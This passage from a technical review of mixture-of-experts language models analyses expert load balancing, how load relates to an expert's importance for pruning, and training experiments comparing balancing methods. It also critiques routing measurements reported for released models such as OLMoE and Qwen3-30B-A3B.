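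Herbst and colleagues also tested the vector's direction, because a long vector is not necessarily useful. For each of 30 experts in OLMoE, they wrote sentences with one word that should activate the expert and a later word that the expert should make more likely. They then estimated how much each expert in the layer directly raised the later word's score. In most cases the tested expert ranked first or among the top eight. However, ranking in the top eight is weak evidence. OLMoE selects eight experts per token and the others contribute nothing, so any selected expert with a positive contribution is in the top eight.

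This estimate also covers only the vector's direct path to the model's output, not its effect through later layers. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) measure the shift in a layer's output separately from the change in loss, because that shift may not affect the prediction.

Summing the norm over tokens gives a version of the exposure formula for the layer output instead of the loss. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, use this sum to approximate the damage from removing an expert:

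$$\hat D_i = \sum_{x:\,i\in S(x)} g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert_2 = T f_i\,\bar c_i,$$

where $\bar c_i$ is the expert's average norm over the tokens that select it. Ranking experts by load amounts to assuming that $\bar c_i$ is the same for all of them. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, make this objection to frequency-based pruning and use $\bar c_i$ alone, so that a rarely selected expert does not get a low score merely for being rare.

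The average has to use the product of gate weight and output length on each token. Suppose an expert has a gate weight of 0.9 and an output of length 1 on one token, and a gate weight of 0.1 and an output of length 9 on another. The norm of its weighted output is 0.9 on both tokens, but multiplying its average gate weight by its average output length gives 2.5. Separate logs of gate weights and output lengths are therefore not enough.

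### Two constructed cases

**Identical experts.** As noted earlier, a layer can have an even load and confident routing even if all its experts compute the same function. With rescaled gate weights, the output of such a layer is

$$y = \sum_{i\in S(x)} g_i(x)\,E(x) = E(x),$$

whichever experts the router selects. If an engineer deletes one and the router chooses another in its place, the output stays exactly the same. The engineer can continue until only k experts are left.

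Setting an expert's output to zero without letting the router choose a replacement gives a very different result from deleting the expert and letting the router choose another. Zeroing shrinks the layer output to $(1-g_i(x))E(x)$, which may be a large loss. It measures how much the expert was contributing, while deletion with a replacement measures how much the model depends on that particular expert.

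Some models start training with identical experts. In *Sparse Upcycling*, Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022) built mixture-of-experts models from the weights of ordinary trained models. As *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes, engineers copy the feed-forward weights into every expert and rescale the outputs so that the new model initially matches the old one. At that point, no expert is more important than another, so no load statistic can identify one that is. According to *SPRI* (2026), later methods add noise or reinitialise some of the weights to make the copies less alike.

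An expert can process many tokens and still add little to the output. Suppose one expert processes half of all tokens with an average gate weight of 0.5, but its output always has length 0.01. Another processes 2% of tokens with an average gate weight of 0.3, and its output always has length 2. Averaged over all tokens, the first adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025 and the second adds 0.02 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.012. The second expert contributes almost five times as much with 4% of the first's load.

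*MoE++* (2024) deliberately introduced "zero experts", which always output zero, so a token that selects one needs less computation. In *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation*, Lv, Sheng and colleagues (2026) added 64 zero experts to the 128 ordinary ones in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and trained the enlarged model to imitate the original. Averaged over eleven benchmarks, zero experts received 51.2% of selections, and accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 74.9% for the original. The average zero expert therefore had about 2.1 times the load of the average ordinary expert, though it computed nothing.

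The model was trained further with the zero experts in place, so the result does not mean that half of the original model's selections were useless. Deleting a zero expert could also change the output, even though it contributes nothing itself, because an ordinary expert would then fill its place.

### Replacement experts

When an engineer deletes an expert permanently, the router selects the next-best expert for each affected token and recomputes the gate weights. Liu and colleagues write the resulting change in the layer output as

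$$y - y^{(-i)} = g_i(x)E_i(x) + \rho_i(x),$$

where $y^{(-i)}$ is the output after the deletion and $\rho_i(x)$ accounts for the replacement and the new gate weights of the remaining experts.

In the first worked example, deleting expert 6 brings in expert 5, with the same gate weights as when a bias promoted it (0.731 for expert 3 and 0.269 for expert 5). The size of the change depends on what expert 5 computes:

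| Treatment of expert 6 | New layer output | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Set its output to zero, with no replacement | (0.62, −1.24) | 1.56 |
| Replace it with expert 5, which outputs the same vector, (4, 1) | (1.81, −1.19) | 0.46 |
| Replace it with expert 5, which outputs the opposite vector, (−4, −1) | (−0.34, −1.73) | 2.62 |

A good replacement removes most of the damage to the output, but a bad one does more damage than no replacement. Even the exact copy changes the output somewhat here, because the router gives it a smaller gate weight than expert 6 had.

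Lasby and colleagues derive a limit on the harm from replacing a deleted expert with a bad substitute. The substitute's gate weight cannot exceed the deleted expert's, so their contributions differ by at most the deleted expert's gate weight times the sum of the lengths of their output vectors. An expert with small gate weights is therefore safer to delete, even if its replacement is unknown.

To see how much replacements matter, Liu and colleagues ranked the experts of four models with and without $\rho_i$, using about half a million tokens. They compared which experts each ranking placed in the lowest quarter or half of a layer. The overlap was mostly about 95% or higher and never below about 85%. Both rankings add up damage over the tokens that select an expert, so the shared exposure factor probably explains part of the agreement. Both also use changes in the layer output, and changes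 in loss may rank experts differently.

### Several deletions at once

The effect of deleting several experts can differ from the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. In the layer of identical experts, deleting any one expert does not change the output, but deleting all of them removes the layer's entire output.

Experts that are active on the same token can also reinforce or cancel each other. If a deletion removes two contributions $a$ and $b$, the squared length of the total is

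$$\lVert a+b\rVert^2 = \lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2 + 2\,a\cdot b.$$

Two equal contributions give four times the squared length of one, instead of twice. Two opposite contributions of equal length give zero.

*Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) estimates interactions between pairs of experts by multiplying the two experts' gate-weighted norms on the tokens that select both. In GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 128 routed experts per layer, these pairwise terms averaged 33% of the size of the single-expert terms. Because norms ignore direction, the estimate treats experts that cancel each other the same as experts that reinforce each other. The 33% figure therefore indicates how large the interactions could be, but it doesn't measure how much extra damage deleting experts together would cause.

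### Effects on other tokens

The exposure formula assumes that tokens which never selected an expert do not notice its deletion. In a Transformer, later attention layers carry information from each token to the tokens after it, so a change at one position can affect predictions elsewhere. It can also change which experts later routers select. Adding the mean loss change $s_i$ on tokens that did not select the expert makes the formula exact:

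$$\Delta L_i = f_i\,d_i + (1-f_i)\,s_i.$$

The added term covers tokens that don't select the expert, so it matters most for rarely selected experts. Expert B had an exposure of 1%, and deleting it raised the loss on those tokens enough to add 0.0005 nat to the average over all tokens. If deleting it also raised the loss on the other 99% of tokens by an average of 0.001 nat, this would add 0.00099 nat and nearly triple the total.

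In an extreme case, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) disrupted attention throughout Qwen3-30B-A3B by removing three of its 6,144 experts (*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*).

### The case for using load

Load still measures part of an expert's total effect. If experts have similar per-token effects and deleting one barely affects the tokens not routed to it, ranking experts by load gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how much deleting each one worsens the model's performance. Measuring load also takes much less compute than testing the deletion of each expert separately.

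How similar the effects need to be depends on how much the loads vary. For experts with positive costs, the exposure formula gives $\ln \Delta L_i = \ln f_i + \ln d_i$. If exposure and per-token effect vary independently, the correlation between log exposure and log cost is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_f}{\sqrt{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_d^2}},$$

where $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_d$ are the standard deviations of $\ln f_i$ and $\ln d_i$. The correlation is 0.95 if log exposure varies three times as much as log effect, 0.71 if they vary equally, and 0.32 if log effect varies three times as much.

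Load balancing reduces $\sigma_f$, the spread of load across experts, so it tends to make load a worse predictor of an expert's effect on the output. In a perfectly balanced layer, all experts have the same load, so load cannot rank them. It should be most useful where training has left large load differences between experts.

An expert's load may be related to its effect on each token. The training feedback loop may make busy experts more useful per token, in which case load would be a better indicator of an expert's total effect. But load would be a worse indicator if rarely selected experts handle unusual tokens that no other expert processes well. If per-token effect were inversely proportional to load, deleting any one expert would have the same total effect, however uneven the load.

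An expert's load depends on the sample of text used to measure it. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping routing frequency in a pruning score when that sample matches the intended task, and removing it when the model has to serve many tasks.

Wang and colleagues studied per-token effect in their looped models by holding total exposure fixed. They disabled the least-used experts and compared the damage with that from disabling random groups of other experts that together received the same number of assignments. Disabling the least-used experts never did less damage than disabling the least harmful random group. This gives no reason to think that rarely used experts matter less per assignment. Load may still help predict the effect of deleting a single expert, since deleting a rarely used one may do little damage simply because few tokens select it.

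## Training experiments on balance and model quality

Since 2017, researchers have tested whether an even load makes a better model by training the same model several times with different degrees of balance. Most of these comparisons measure quality by perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats. A model with a perplexity of 36 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 36 equally likely tokens. A 1% difference in perplexity corresponds to about 0.01 nat of loss.

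### From collapse to an even load

Shazeer and colleagues trained six 256-expert models with different balancing penalties, each for ten epochs on about 829 million words of news sentences. The effective number of experts in the table is calculated from the CV of the load as $N_2 = N/(1+\text{CV}^2)$.

| Weight on importance | Weight on load | CV of load | $N_2$ | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
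| 0 | 0 | 3.01 | 25 | 39.8 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.17 | 249 | 35.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 253 | 35.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 255 | 35.6 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 256 | 35.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 256 | 35.7 |

The five models trained with a penalty each had a loss about 0.11 nat lower than the model trained without one. Among these five, perplexity did not depend on how even the load was. The load had little room to become more even, since even the least balanced of the five had an effective number of experts of 249 out of 256.

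Another of their models, which was balanced and had 32 experts, reached a perplexity of 39.7 with almost the same computation per word. The unbalanced model did no better with eight times as many experts, and its effective number of experts was 25. In this case, the load index roughly matched the capacity that the model had lost to the collapse. This is only one pair of runs, so the close match may be partly luck.

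None of the six models had an effective number between 25 and 249. The experiment therefore supports removing extreme imbalance, but it can't show at what point milder imbalance starts to reduce model quality.

### Replacing the penalty with biases

Wang, Gao and colleagues compared a load-balancing loss with their bias method in models whose load was already fairly even. The smaller model had 1 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, and the larger had 3 billion and was trained on 200 billion. Replacing the loss with biases lowered validation perplexity from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger. Both improvements equal about 0.006 nat of cross-entropy, a small fraction of what Shazeer and colleagues gained by preventing collapse. The biases also lowered MaxVio, from 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.52 in the larger to 0.04 in both.

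The models may have improved for reasons other than better balance. A load-balancing loss adds a gradient that can pull the router away from the experts that predict best. When the researchers varied the strength of the loss from 0 to 0.01, strong penalties gave an even load but noticeably worse perplexity. Switching to biases both removes this gradient and evens out the load, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

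The tests of variants of the bias method come closer to separating the effect of balance from that of the balancing gradient, because none of the variants has such a gradient. Some changed the update rule, and others multiplied the router's scores by a factor instead of adding a bias. Across seven settings, MaxVio ranged from 0.028 to 0.048 and perplexity from 9.50 to 9.54, with no visible relation between them. The most balanced model had a perplexity of 9.53, while the model with the lowest perplexity, 9.50, had the second-highest MaxVio. The spread in perplexity among these variants is two thirds as large as the gap between the bias method and the load-balancing loss, so that gap is not large compared with the effect of minor design choices.

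Wang, Gao and colleagues also defined the loss over a single sequence of text, but adjusted the biases using counts from a whole batch. The loss therefore imposed a much stricter balance requirement.

### Evenness within a text

Qiu and colleagues tested this requirement by changing the set of tokens over which the load-balancing loss counts assignments. They trained models of three sizes and measured average perplexity on eight sets of held-out text, including code, mathematics, law and literature.

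| Parameters | Training tokens | Narrow balancing | Perplexity | Wide balancing | Perplexity | Loss reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 sequences | 8.167 | 512 sequences | 8.038 | 0.016 nat |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 sequences | 7.347 | 512 sequences | 7.198 | 0.020 nat |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 sequences | 5.778 | 512 sequences | 5.603 | 0.031 nat |
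| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 sequences | 5.862 | 128 sequences | 5.779 | 0.014 nat |

These gains are two to five times as large as the 0.006 nat from replacing the loss with biases, although the test texts differ. They also take little extra computation. Widening the balancing from two sequences to eight improved perplexity more than keeping it narrow and letting each token use six experts instead of four, which adds 50% to the experts' computation. In the smallest model, widening from two sequences to 128 gave about 90% of the improvement from widening to 512.

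Results on question-answering benchmarks mostly show the same trend but are noisier. In the 15-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 48.1% to 54.3%, while accuracy on the Chinese exam questions of C-Eval stayed at about 64.3%. In the smallest model, GSM8K accuracy was 28.8% with 128 sequences and 25.4% with 512, although perplexity was slightly worse with 128. A difference of a few points on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about balancing.

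Counting over more sequences makes the counts less noisy, because they cover more tokens, and the router no longer has to spread each text over all the experts. Qiu and colleagues also counted over random samples from the whole batch, which separate these two effects because they are as small as a micro-batch but cover varied text. After 120 billion tokens, perplexity was 8.167 with micro-batches, 8.041 with the random samples and 8.038 with the whole batch, so the samples gave 98% of the whole batch's improvement over micro-batches. After 400 billion tokens, they gave 91%.

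In this experiment, the models improved because training stopped enforcing balance within each text. The better models also had a less even load across experts on mathematical text.

Qiu and colleagues also trained their smallest model with biases, and the advantage that Wang, Gao and colleagues had found for biases did not reappear when both methods counted over the same tokens. With biases, perplexity was 8.521 when the counts came from four sequences and 8.080 when they came from 512. The load-balancing loss did better in both cases, slightly in one and clearly in the other. However, the models differ in more than the balancing method, because the one with biases used a sigmoid router and the others used a softmax router.

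### The MoE Routing Testbed

On ordinary text, nobody knows which expert a token should go to. Falke and colleagues therefore built their testbed on data where a good assignment is at least plausible. The text is split equally among eight languages, and the model routes each token to four of its 32 experts (k = 4), so each language could have four experts to itself. The model has a single layer and 270 million parameters, of which each token uses 50 million, and it trains on about 10.5 billion tokens.

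The researchers first built reference routers by forcing tokens to the experts of their language. Forcing every token gave worse results than letting the router learn all its assignments, even though this forced routing is nearly ideal by both of the testbed's statistics. Each token goes to all four experts of its language and the languages are equally common, so the load is even apart from chance variation within a batch, and each expert receives tokens from only one language. The best results came from forcing only the tokens that a small classifier could confidently assign to a language, about half of the total, and letting the router assign the rest. Digits, punctuation and names occur in every language, so sending them to separate experts probably makes several experts learn the same thing.

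Falke and colleagues then trained 98 models with learned routers. They varied the balancing method, its strength, and the number of sequences over which it balanced the load, from one to all 64 in the batch. The methods were the load-balancing loss, biases, an algorithm that gives every expert exactly the same number of tokens, and a faster approximation of it. When the load-balancing loss covered only one sequence, stronger balancing raised utilisation but lowered purity (the largest share of an expert's tokens from one language) by a corresponding amount. Covering more sequences reduced this trade-off. With enough sequences, all four methods worked well, and the differences between them were small compared with the effect of the number of sequences.

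A combined measure of utilisation and purity had a rank correlation of −0.80 with validation loss across the 98 models, so models that did well on both statistics usually predicted better. Part of this correlation comes from purity, so it doesn't measure the value of balance alone. When the researchers trained the same 98 configurations on Dolma3, an ordinary mixture of training text, the correlation between the testbed statistics and the new losses was only −0.28. They attribute the drop to noise, because small models trained on uneven data differ little from one router to another. Another possible reason is that ordinary text has no eight equal groups for the experts to divide up, in which case the testbed exaggerates how much these statistics matter.

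A larger experiment on Dolma3 supports the finding about scope. The three models each had 9.6 billion parameters and 128 experts in every other layer, and were trained on 2 trillion tokens with the same balancing loss strength. They differed only in whether the balancing loss covered 4, 16 or 64 sequences. Utilisation was about 0.96 in all three, meaning that about 4% of assignments would have to move to make the load exactly even. But validation loss fell with each increase in scope, most of all on specialised text such as scientific papers and mathematics, and utilisation did not reflect these differences.

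Two variations of the testbed show that the best degree of balance depends on the rest of the design. When experts had a capacity limit and dropped the tokens above it, strong balancing over single sequences gave the lowest loss, whereas without the limit the best models had combined high utilisation with high purity. Strong balancing kept tokens from being dropped, and dropping tokens raised the loss more than specialisation lowered it. When the researchers instead split the experts into smaller ones, the best models had lower utilisation than before. In a deeper version with four mixture-of-experts layers, utilisation varied widely in the first layer but was very high for every model in the last, so an average over layers would partly hide the differences between models.

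### φ-balancing and the strength of the penalty

Chen and colleagues report that φ-balancing gave lower validation loss than both the Switch loss and biases at four model sizes, from 111 million to 986 million active parameters. They also varied the batch size for the largest model. With a batch size of 32, φ-balancing scored higher than the Switch loss by 0.64 points on HellaSwag (choosing the right ending for a passage), 0.92 on MMLU (exam questions) and 1.38 on C-Eval. With a batch size of 512, the differences were 0.36, 0.44 and 0.49 points.

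The shrinking advantage fits the results on scope, since the Switch loss gains more from larger batches than φ-balancing does. But scope probably does not fully explain the advantage. At its best setting, φ-balancing averages over little more than two batches. With a batch size of 32, it therefore covers fewer sequences than the Switch loss does at 128, yet it still scored higher on all three benchmarks. The differences are small for benchmarks of this kind. In the looped-model experiments of Wang, Ma and colleagues, for example, a single HellaSwag score has a standard error of about 0.5 points, although comparing two models on the same questions reduces the uncertainty.

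Chen and colleagues also compared eleven choices of the function φ with everything else fixed. Better balance mostly came with better quality, and the rank correlation between MaxVio and validation loss was 0.92. Negative entropy gave the best balance and the lowest loss, 3.084 compared with 3.098 for the sum of squares.

This may not be a direct effect of balance on quality. The functions differ greatly in strength at the same coefficient. Near an even load with N experts, the slope of negative entropy changes N times as fast as that of half the sum of squares, so with 16 experts its balancing push is 16 times as strong. One of the eleven functions, the plain sum of the probabilities, has the same slope for every expert, so by the formula it exerts no balancing push. It had the highest loss (3.142) with a MaxVio of 0.770, but another function had a higher MaxVio (0.810) and a lower loss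 (3.125).

Some of the differences in the table may be noise. Tsallis entropy with its parameter set to 1.10 is similar to negative entropy, and with 16 experts its push near an even load is 83% as strong. Training with it nonetheless gave a loss 0.026 nat higher, almost twice the difference between negative entropy and the sum of squares. Either the loss is surprisingly sensitive to the exact function, or training runs with almost the same penalty can differ by about this much.

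In another test, Chen and colleagues kept negative entropy and varied the coefficient of the balancing loss from 0.001 to 0.015, together with the learning rate. Higher coefficients sharply lowered the Gini coefficient but barely changed validation accuracy. This test is close to ideal because it varies the strength of the balancing loss without changing the method, but a stronger penalty also adds a stronger gradient, which could cancel a small benefit from the more even load. Shazeer and colleagues found a similar result when they varied their penalty weights a hundredfold without affecting perplexity. Once a penalty is strong enough to prevent collapse, making the load more even seems to do little for quality.

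The largest reported gains come from fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a specific task). Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three models with about 16 billion parameters separately for each of seven benchmarks. Average accuracy was 2.0, 2.6 and 2.7 points higher with φ-balancing than with the Switch loss, and φ-balancing did better in 19 of the 21 cases. When they fine-tuned DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the model with the 2.6-point gain, once on a mixture of all seven tasks, the average gain was only 0.4 points. That run was shorter and used a smaller adapter (the set of added weights that fine-tuning adjusts), so the two results are not directly comparable, but the smaller gain suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the fine-tuning setup.

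### Looped models with less even load and lower loss

Wang, Ma and colleagues trained looped models with differently shaped repeated blocks. From one shape to the next, they doubled the number of experts per layer, halved the number of layers and doubled the number of passes, so the block always had 64 experts in total and each token always used 32 expert calls. They trained each shape in two versions, one with separate attention weights for each pass and one that shared them across passes.

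| Experts per layer, layers, passes | Jain's index, separate attention | Loss, separate attention | Jain's index, shared attention | Loss, shared attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 2 | 0.947 | 2.511 | 0.921 | 2.522 |
| 16, 4, 4 | 0.898 | 2.506 | 0.849 | 2.520 |
| 32, 2, 8 | 0.839 | 2.501 | 0.807 | 2.531 |
| 64, 1, 16 | 0.805 | 2.499 | 0.731 | 2.548 |

The researchers measured the losses after 100 billion training tokens. They measured Jain's index after 20 billion tokens, when the loss with separate attention was 2.666 for the first shape and 2.659 for the last.

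With separate attention, the load became less even at each step and the loss fell by 0.012 nat overall. With shared attention, the load also became less even, but the loss ended 0.026 nat higher. Declining balance therefore did not consistently accompany a better or worse model. For each shape, the version with separate attention had a more even load and a lower loss than the version with shared attention. It also had 34 to 63 million more parameters, which alone may explain its lower loss.

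Jain's index is not strictly comparable between layers of different shapes, and the choice of scale affects the conclusion here. With separate attention, the first and last values of the index correspond to CVs of about 0.24 and 0.49, so the CV doubled and the load became less even. But the highest possible CV also rises, from 1.73 with 8 experts to 5.57 with 64. As a fraction of that maximum, the CV fell from 14% to 9%, so by this measure the last model is further from total collapse than the first.

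The loss differences are probably real. The 0.012 nat improvement is about 40 times as large as the 0.0003 nat change in loss after 20 billion tokens when one model was retrained from a different random starting point. However, this retraining was done only once, for one model shape, and with the training text in the same order.

The more serious limitation is that the experiment didn't vary balance directly. All the models used the same load-balancing loss with the same strength, and Jain's index changed as a side effect of the new shapes. Wider layers give the router more experts to choose from, which could both improve the model and make an even load harder to achieve. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be better with a less even load, but not that the uneven load helped or that the last model would get worse if a stronger penalty evened it out.

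Other comparisons in the same study show that a change in architecture can easily outweigh any effect of balance. In the models with eight experts in each of eight layers, increasing the number of passes from two to eight lowered the loss by 0.092 nat, while the load became only slightly less even. The extra passes quadruple the block's computation, which is a much more likely cause of the improvement than the small change in balance.

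### An emotion classifier with a collapsed router

Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026), in *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, studied a much smaller model that classifies the emotion in a speaker's utterance as anger, sadness, excitement or neutral. The model combines text, sound and motion-capture data, and its last stage has seven experts. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz trained it on 3,838 utterances without a balancing penalty.

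In the basic version, a weighted sum combines the three kinds of data before they reach the experts. The second version first lets each kind of data attend to the other two. This change raised what the researchers call the effective number of experts from 1.88 to 3.25, averaged over three runs of each version. Accuracy on a held-out set of speakers, averaged over six runs, was 66.5% for the basic version and 67.8% for the second, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.65).

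Their effective number is the exponential of the router's entropy for a single utterance, averaged over utterances, whereas $N_2$ and exp(H) are computed from load shares. It is therefore close to 1 both for a collapsed router and for a confident one that spreads utterances evenly across experts. The increase from 1.88 to 3.25 directly shows only that the router divided each utterance's weight among more experts on average.

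The researchers also counted how often each expert had the highest weight, and these counts do indicate an uneven load in the basic version. In the most extreme run, one of two experts had the highest weight for 99.1% of the test utterances, and three experts never did. This run was the most accurate of the six with the basic version, at 71.6%. The model has no top-k selection, so all seven experts process every utterance and receive at least a little training. Even an expert with tiny weights therefore can't be dead in the sense used for language models.

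Hussamuddin and Fayyaz suggest that using more experts brought no benefit because the experts had not learned complementary functions. With so few training examples, spreading the training over more experts may even leave each with too little to learn from. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it, since they did not compare the experts' outputs or remove any experts. The attention step also adds parameters and changes the input to both the router and the experts. If these changes harmed the classifier, they could have hidden a benefit from the broader routing.

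The accuracy measurements are also too noisy to rule out a useful gain. The basic version's accuracy ranged from 58.2% to 71.6% across runs that differed only in their random seed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two versions extends from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 7.3 points. With this much variation, an experiment would need about 85 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points.

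## Load measured in trained language models

Researchers who study a released model rarely have its training batches, so they choose their own text and count expert assignments on it. Their samples range from web pages to the last token of exam questions, and results for the same model can differ greatly.

### Mixed text, mathematics and code

In *PRIME*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the routing of Qwen3-30B-A3B on 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens, drawn from web text, code and mathematics. They found near-zero use for 24.5% of the experts, about 1,500 of the model's 6,144. They do not state a threshold for "near-zero", so this percentage is hard to compare with dead-expert fractions from other studies.

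Chance can't explain so many idle experts. The sample has 65,536 tokens, so an even load would give each expert 4,096, and under random selection that count would typically vary by only about 60. But the sample's 32 sequences cover few subjects and languages, so some of the idle experts may be heavily used on other text.

*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.43 for expert activations in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which selects six of 64 routed experts per token, on the math7K set of mathematics problems. A layer in which 57% of the experts shared all the work equally would have the same value, while a layer that sent every token to the same six experts would have a value of 0.906. The paper also reports that several experts have activation rates above 10%. It doesn't specify whether this is a fraction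 of tokens, for which an even load would give 9.4%, or of assignments, for which it would give 1.6%, but the Gini coefficient is the same in both cases.

On program code, OLMoE also had a high MaxVio in the runs by Hou and Yurtsever described earlier, even with a load-balancing loss.

### How a balanced model can be uneven on one task

Training may have balanced these models well and still left them uneven on mathematics or code. Suppose a task makes up a fraction $\pi$ of the training text. An expert's overall load share is then

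$$q_i = \pi\,q_i^{\text{task}} + (1-\pi)\,q_i^{\text{rest}}.$$

If training has given every expert an overall share of exactly $1/N$, an expert's share on the task can be at most $1/(\pi N)$, because its share on the remaining text cannot be negative. Its utilisation ratio on the task can therefore be as high as $1/\pi$. For a task that makes up 20% of the text ($\pi = 0.2$), an expert could have five times its fair share.

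Top-k selection also limits the utilisation ratio to N/k. When $\pi$ is below k/N, this limit is stricter than the one set by balance over the whole corpus, so every token of the task could go to the same k experts even if the corpus as a whole is balanced. This applies to any task that makes up less than 12.5% of the training text in OLMoE, 9.4% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite or 6.25% in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

For example, suppose mathematics is 5% of the training text of a model with Qwen3-30B-A3B's shape, and all its tokens use the same eight experts. Each of these experts has a load share of 12.5% on mathematics, which contributes 0.625% to its overall share. An even overall share is 0.78%, so the remaining 0.16% can come from other text. If the other text evens out the load across all experts, MaxVio would be 0 over the corpus but 15, the highest possible value, on mathematics.

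This reasoning assumes that the balancing method covers batches of mixed text, not single sequences.

### Hebrew and Japanese

Bar Joseph and colleagues compared load in Hebrew and English on 1,300 pairs of passages from talks and a translation benchmark. They processed each language separately, with 100,000 to 160,000 tokens per language. The passages in each pair are translations of each other, so differences in subject matter cannot explain differences in load.

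In the last layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, load entropy dropped sharply for Hebrew, as a few experts took a growing share of the load. It dropped little for English. The same pattern appeared in Nemotron-3-Nano, an NVIDIA model that combines attention with another type of layer, and a similar one appeared for Japanese. In the layers with the most concentrated load, the gap between languages exceeded one standard deviation across passages.

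Bar Joseph and colleagues attribute the concentration to the small amount of Hebrew in the models' training text. The tokenizer could also contribute. If it splits Hebrew words into short fragments, Hebrew text has fewer distinct tokens, and the router may send them to fewer experts. For this reason, the researchers include tokenization statistics in their checks.

They then continued training both models on a mixture of about 60% Hebrew and 40% English. The load on Hebrew became more even, and scores on Hebrew benchmarks improved. The concentration in the last layers largely disappeared in Nemotron, but a little remained in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

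However, this training included a load-balancing loss with a strength of 0.002. In a perfectly balanced model, a language that makes up 60% of the text can load an expert at no more than 1.67 times its fair share, but this limit does not apply to a language that makes up a very small fraction of the text. The new mixture and the loss together therefore pushed the Hebrew load towards evenness. In a trial run without the loss, routing stayed closer to the original model's. The additional Hebrew text could also have raised the benchmark scores without any change in routing, so the improvement in both does not show that one caused the other.

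### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. He, Lin and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems for 300 steps, with 2,048 answers per step. The CV of the expert load and the ratio of the busiest expert's load to the mean both rose during training. They rose more slowly with the researchers' method, which adds controlled noise to some of the router's scores while the model generates answers.

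The CV in this comparison is computed from counts summed across layers by expert number, although experts with the same number in different layers are unrelated. If the loads in different layers are independent, pooling L layers divides the CV by about $\sqrt{L}$. With 48 layers, a pooled CV of 0.1 would correspond to a CV of about 0.7 within each layer. The increase probably reflects growing imbalance within layers, but the pooled values understate its size.

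The researchers counted assignments on the model's own answers, so the text also changed during training. The answers became more alike, which could concentrate the load even if the routing of any given text stayed the same. Measuring successive versions of the model on one fixed text would separate this effect from changes in routing.

Imbalance that grows during reinforcement learning is not necessarily harmful. When He, Lin and colleagues added a load-balancing loss with a strength of 0.01, training collapsed. The best version before the collapse solved 28.3% of problems on average over four benchmarks, compared with 38.9% after training without the loss. They report only this strength, and a weaker loss might have done less damage.

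### The Standing Committee study

*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined three released models, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. It grouped the exam's 57 subjects into nine areas, such as physics, humanities and law with business. A small group of experts, which the paper calls a Standing Committee, dominated the routing in every area. If experts specialised by subject, different areas should use different experts.

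For each question, they recorded the routing weights in every layer at the last token of the prompt. They averaged these weights over the questions in each area and ranked the experts. An expert became a candidate for the committee if it was among the top k in more than 80% of the areas, or at least eight of the nine. They then removed any candidate if another had both a better average rank and a more stable one.

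The areas shared most of their top experts. Their average Jaccard similarity was about 0.87 in all three models. Jaccard similarity is the number of top experts that two areas have in common divided by the number that appear in either area's top set. On average, two areas shared about 7.4 or 7.5 of their eight top experts in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 5.6 of six in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Random sets would share one expert or fewer on average.

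The researchers also found a Gini coefficient between 0.90 and 0.95 for the average routing weights. In the layers they chose as examples, committees of two to five experts received up to 70.5% of the routing weight. They conclude that sparse routing naturally concentrates computation in a general-purpose core, and that load-balancing losses may work against this tendency and make training less efficient.

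### What the Gini coefficient would be without a committee

Top-k routing alone can produce a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for a single token. If a token's weight is spread evenly over k of N experts and the others get nothing, the coefficient is 1 − k/N. Uneven weights among the k experts raise it further. In the first worked example, two of eight experts received weights of 0.622 and 0.378, so the token's coefficient is 0.78, slightly above the 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 that equal weights would give. Averaging over many tokens lowers the coefficient only if the tokens use different experts.

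Wang, Xu and colleagues do not compare their results with this baseline, but the calculation needs only k and N:

| Model | Experts selected | 1 − k/N | Measured Gini, average over layers | Measured Gini, lowest and highest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.875 | 0.896 | 0.881 and 0.908 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.906 | 0.921 | 0.909 and 0.936 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.941 and 0.961 |

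The measured averages exceed the baseline by only 0.021, 0.014 and 0.009. If exactly k experts carried all the weight, the Gini coefficient among those k would be about 0.15, which is a mild inequality. The researchers suggest that larger pools of experts amplify the dominance of a few, noting that Qwen3-30B-A3B has the highest coefficient. But the baseline rises with N/k, and Qwen3-30B-A3B exceeds it by the least.

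The committees' shares of the routing weight have a similar baseline. If k experts have equal weight, any m of them hold m/k of the total.

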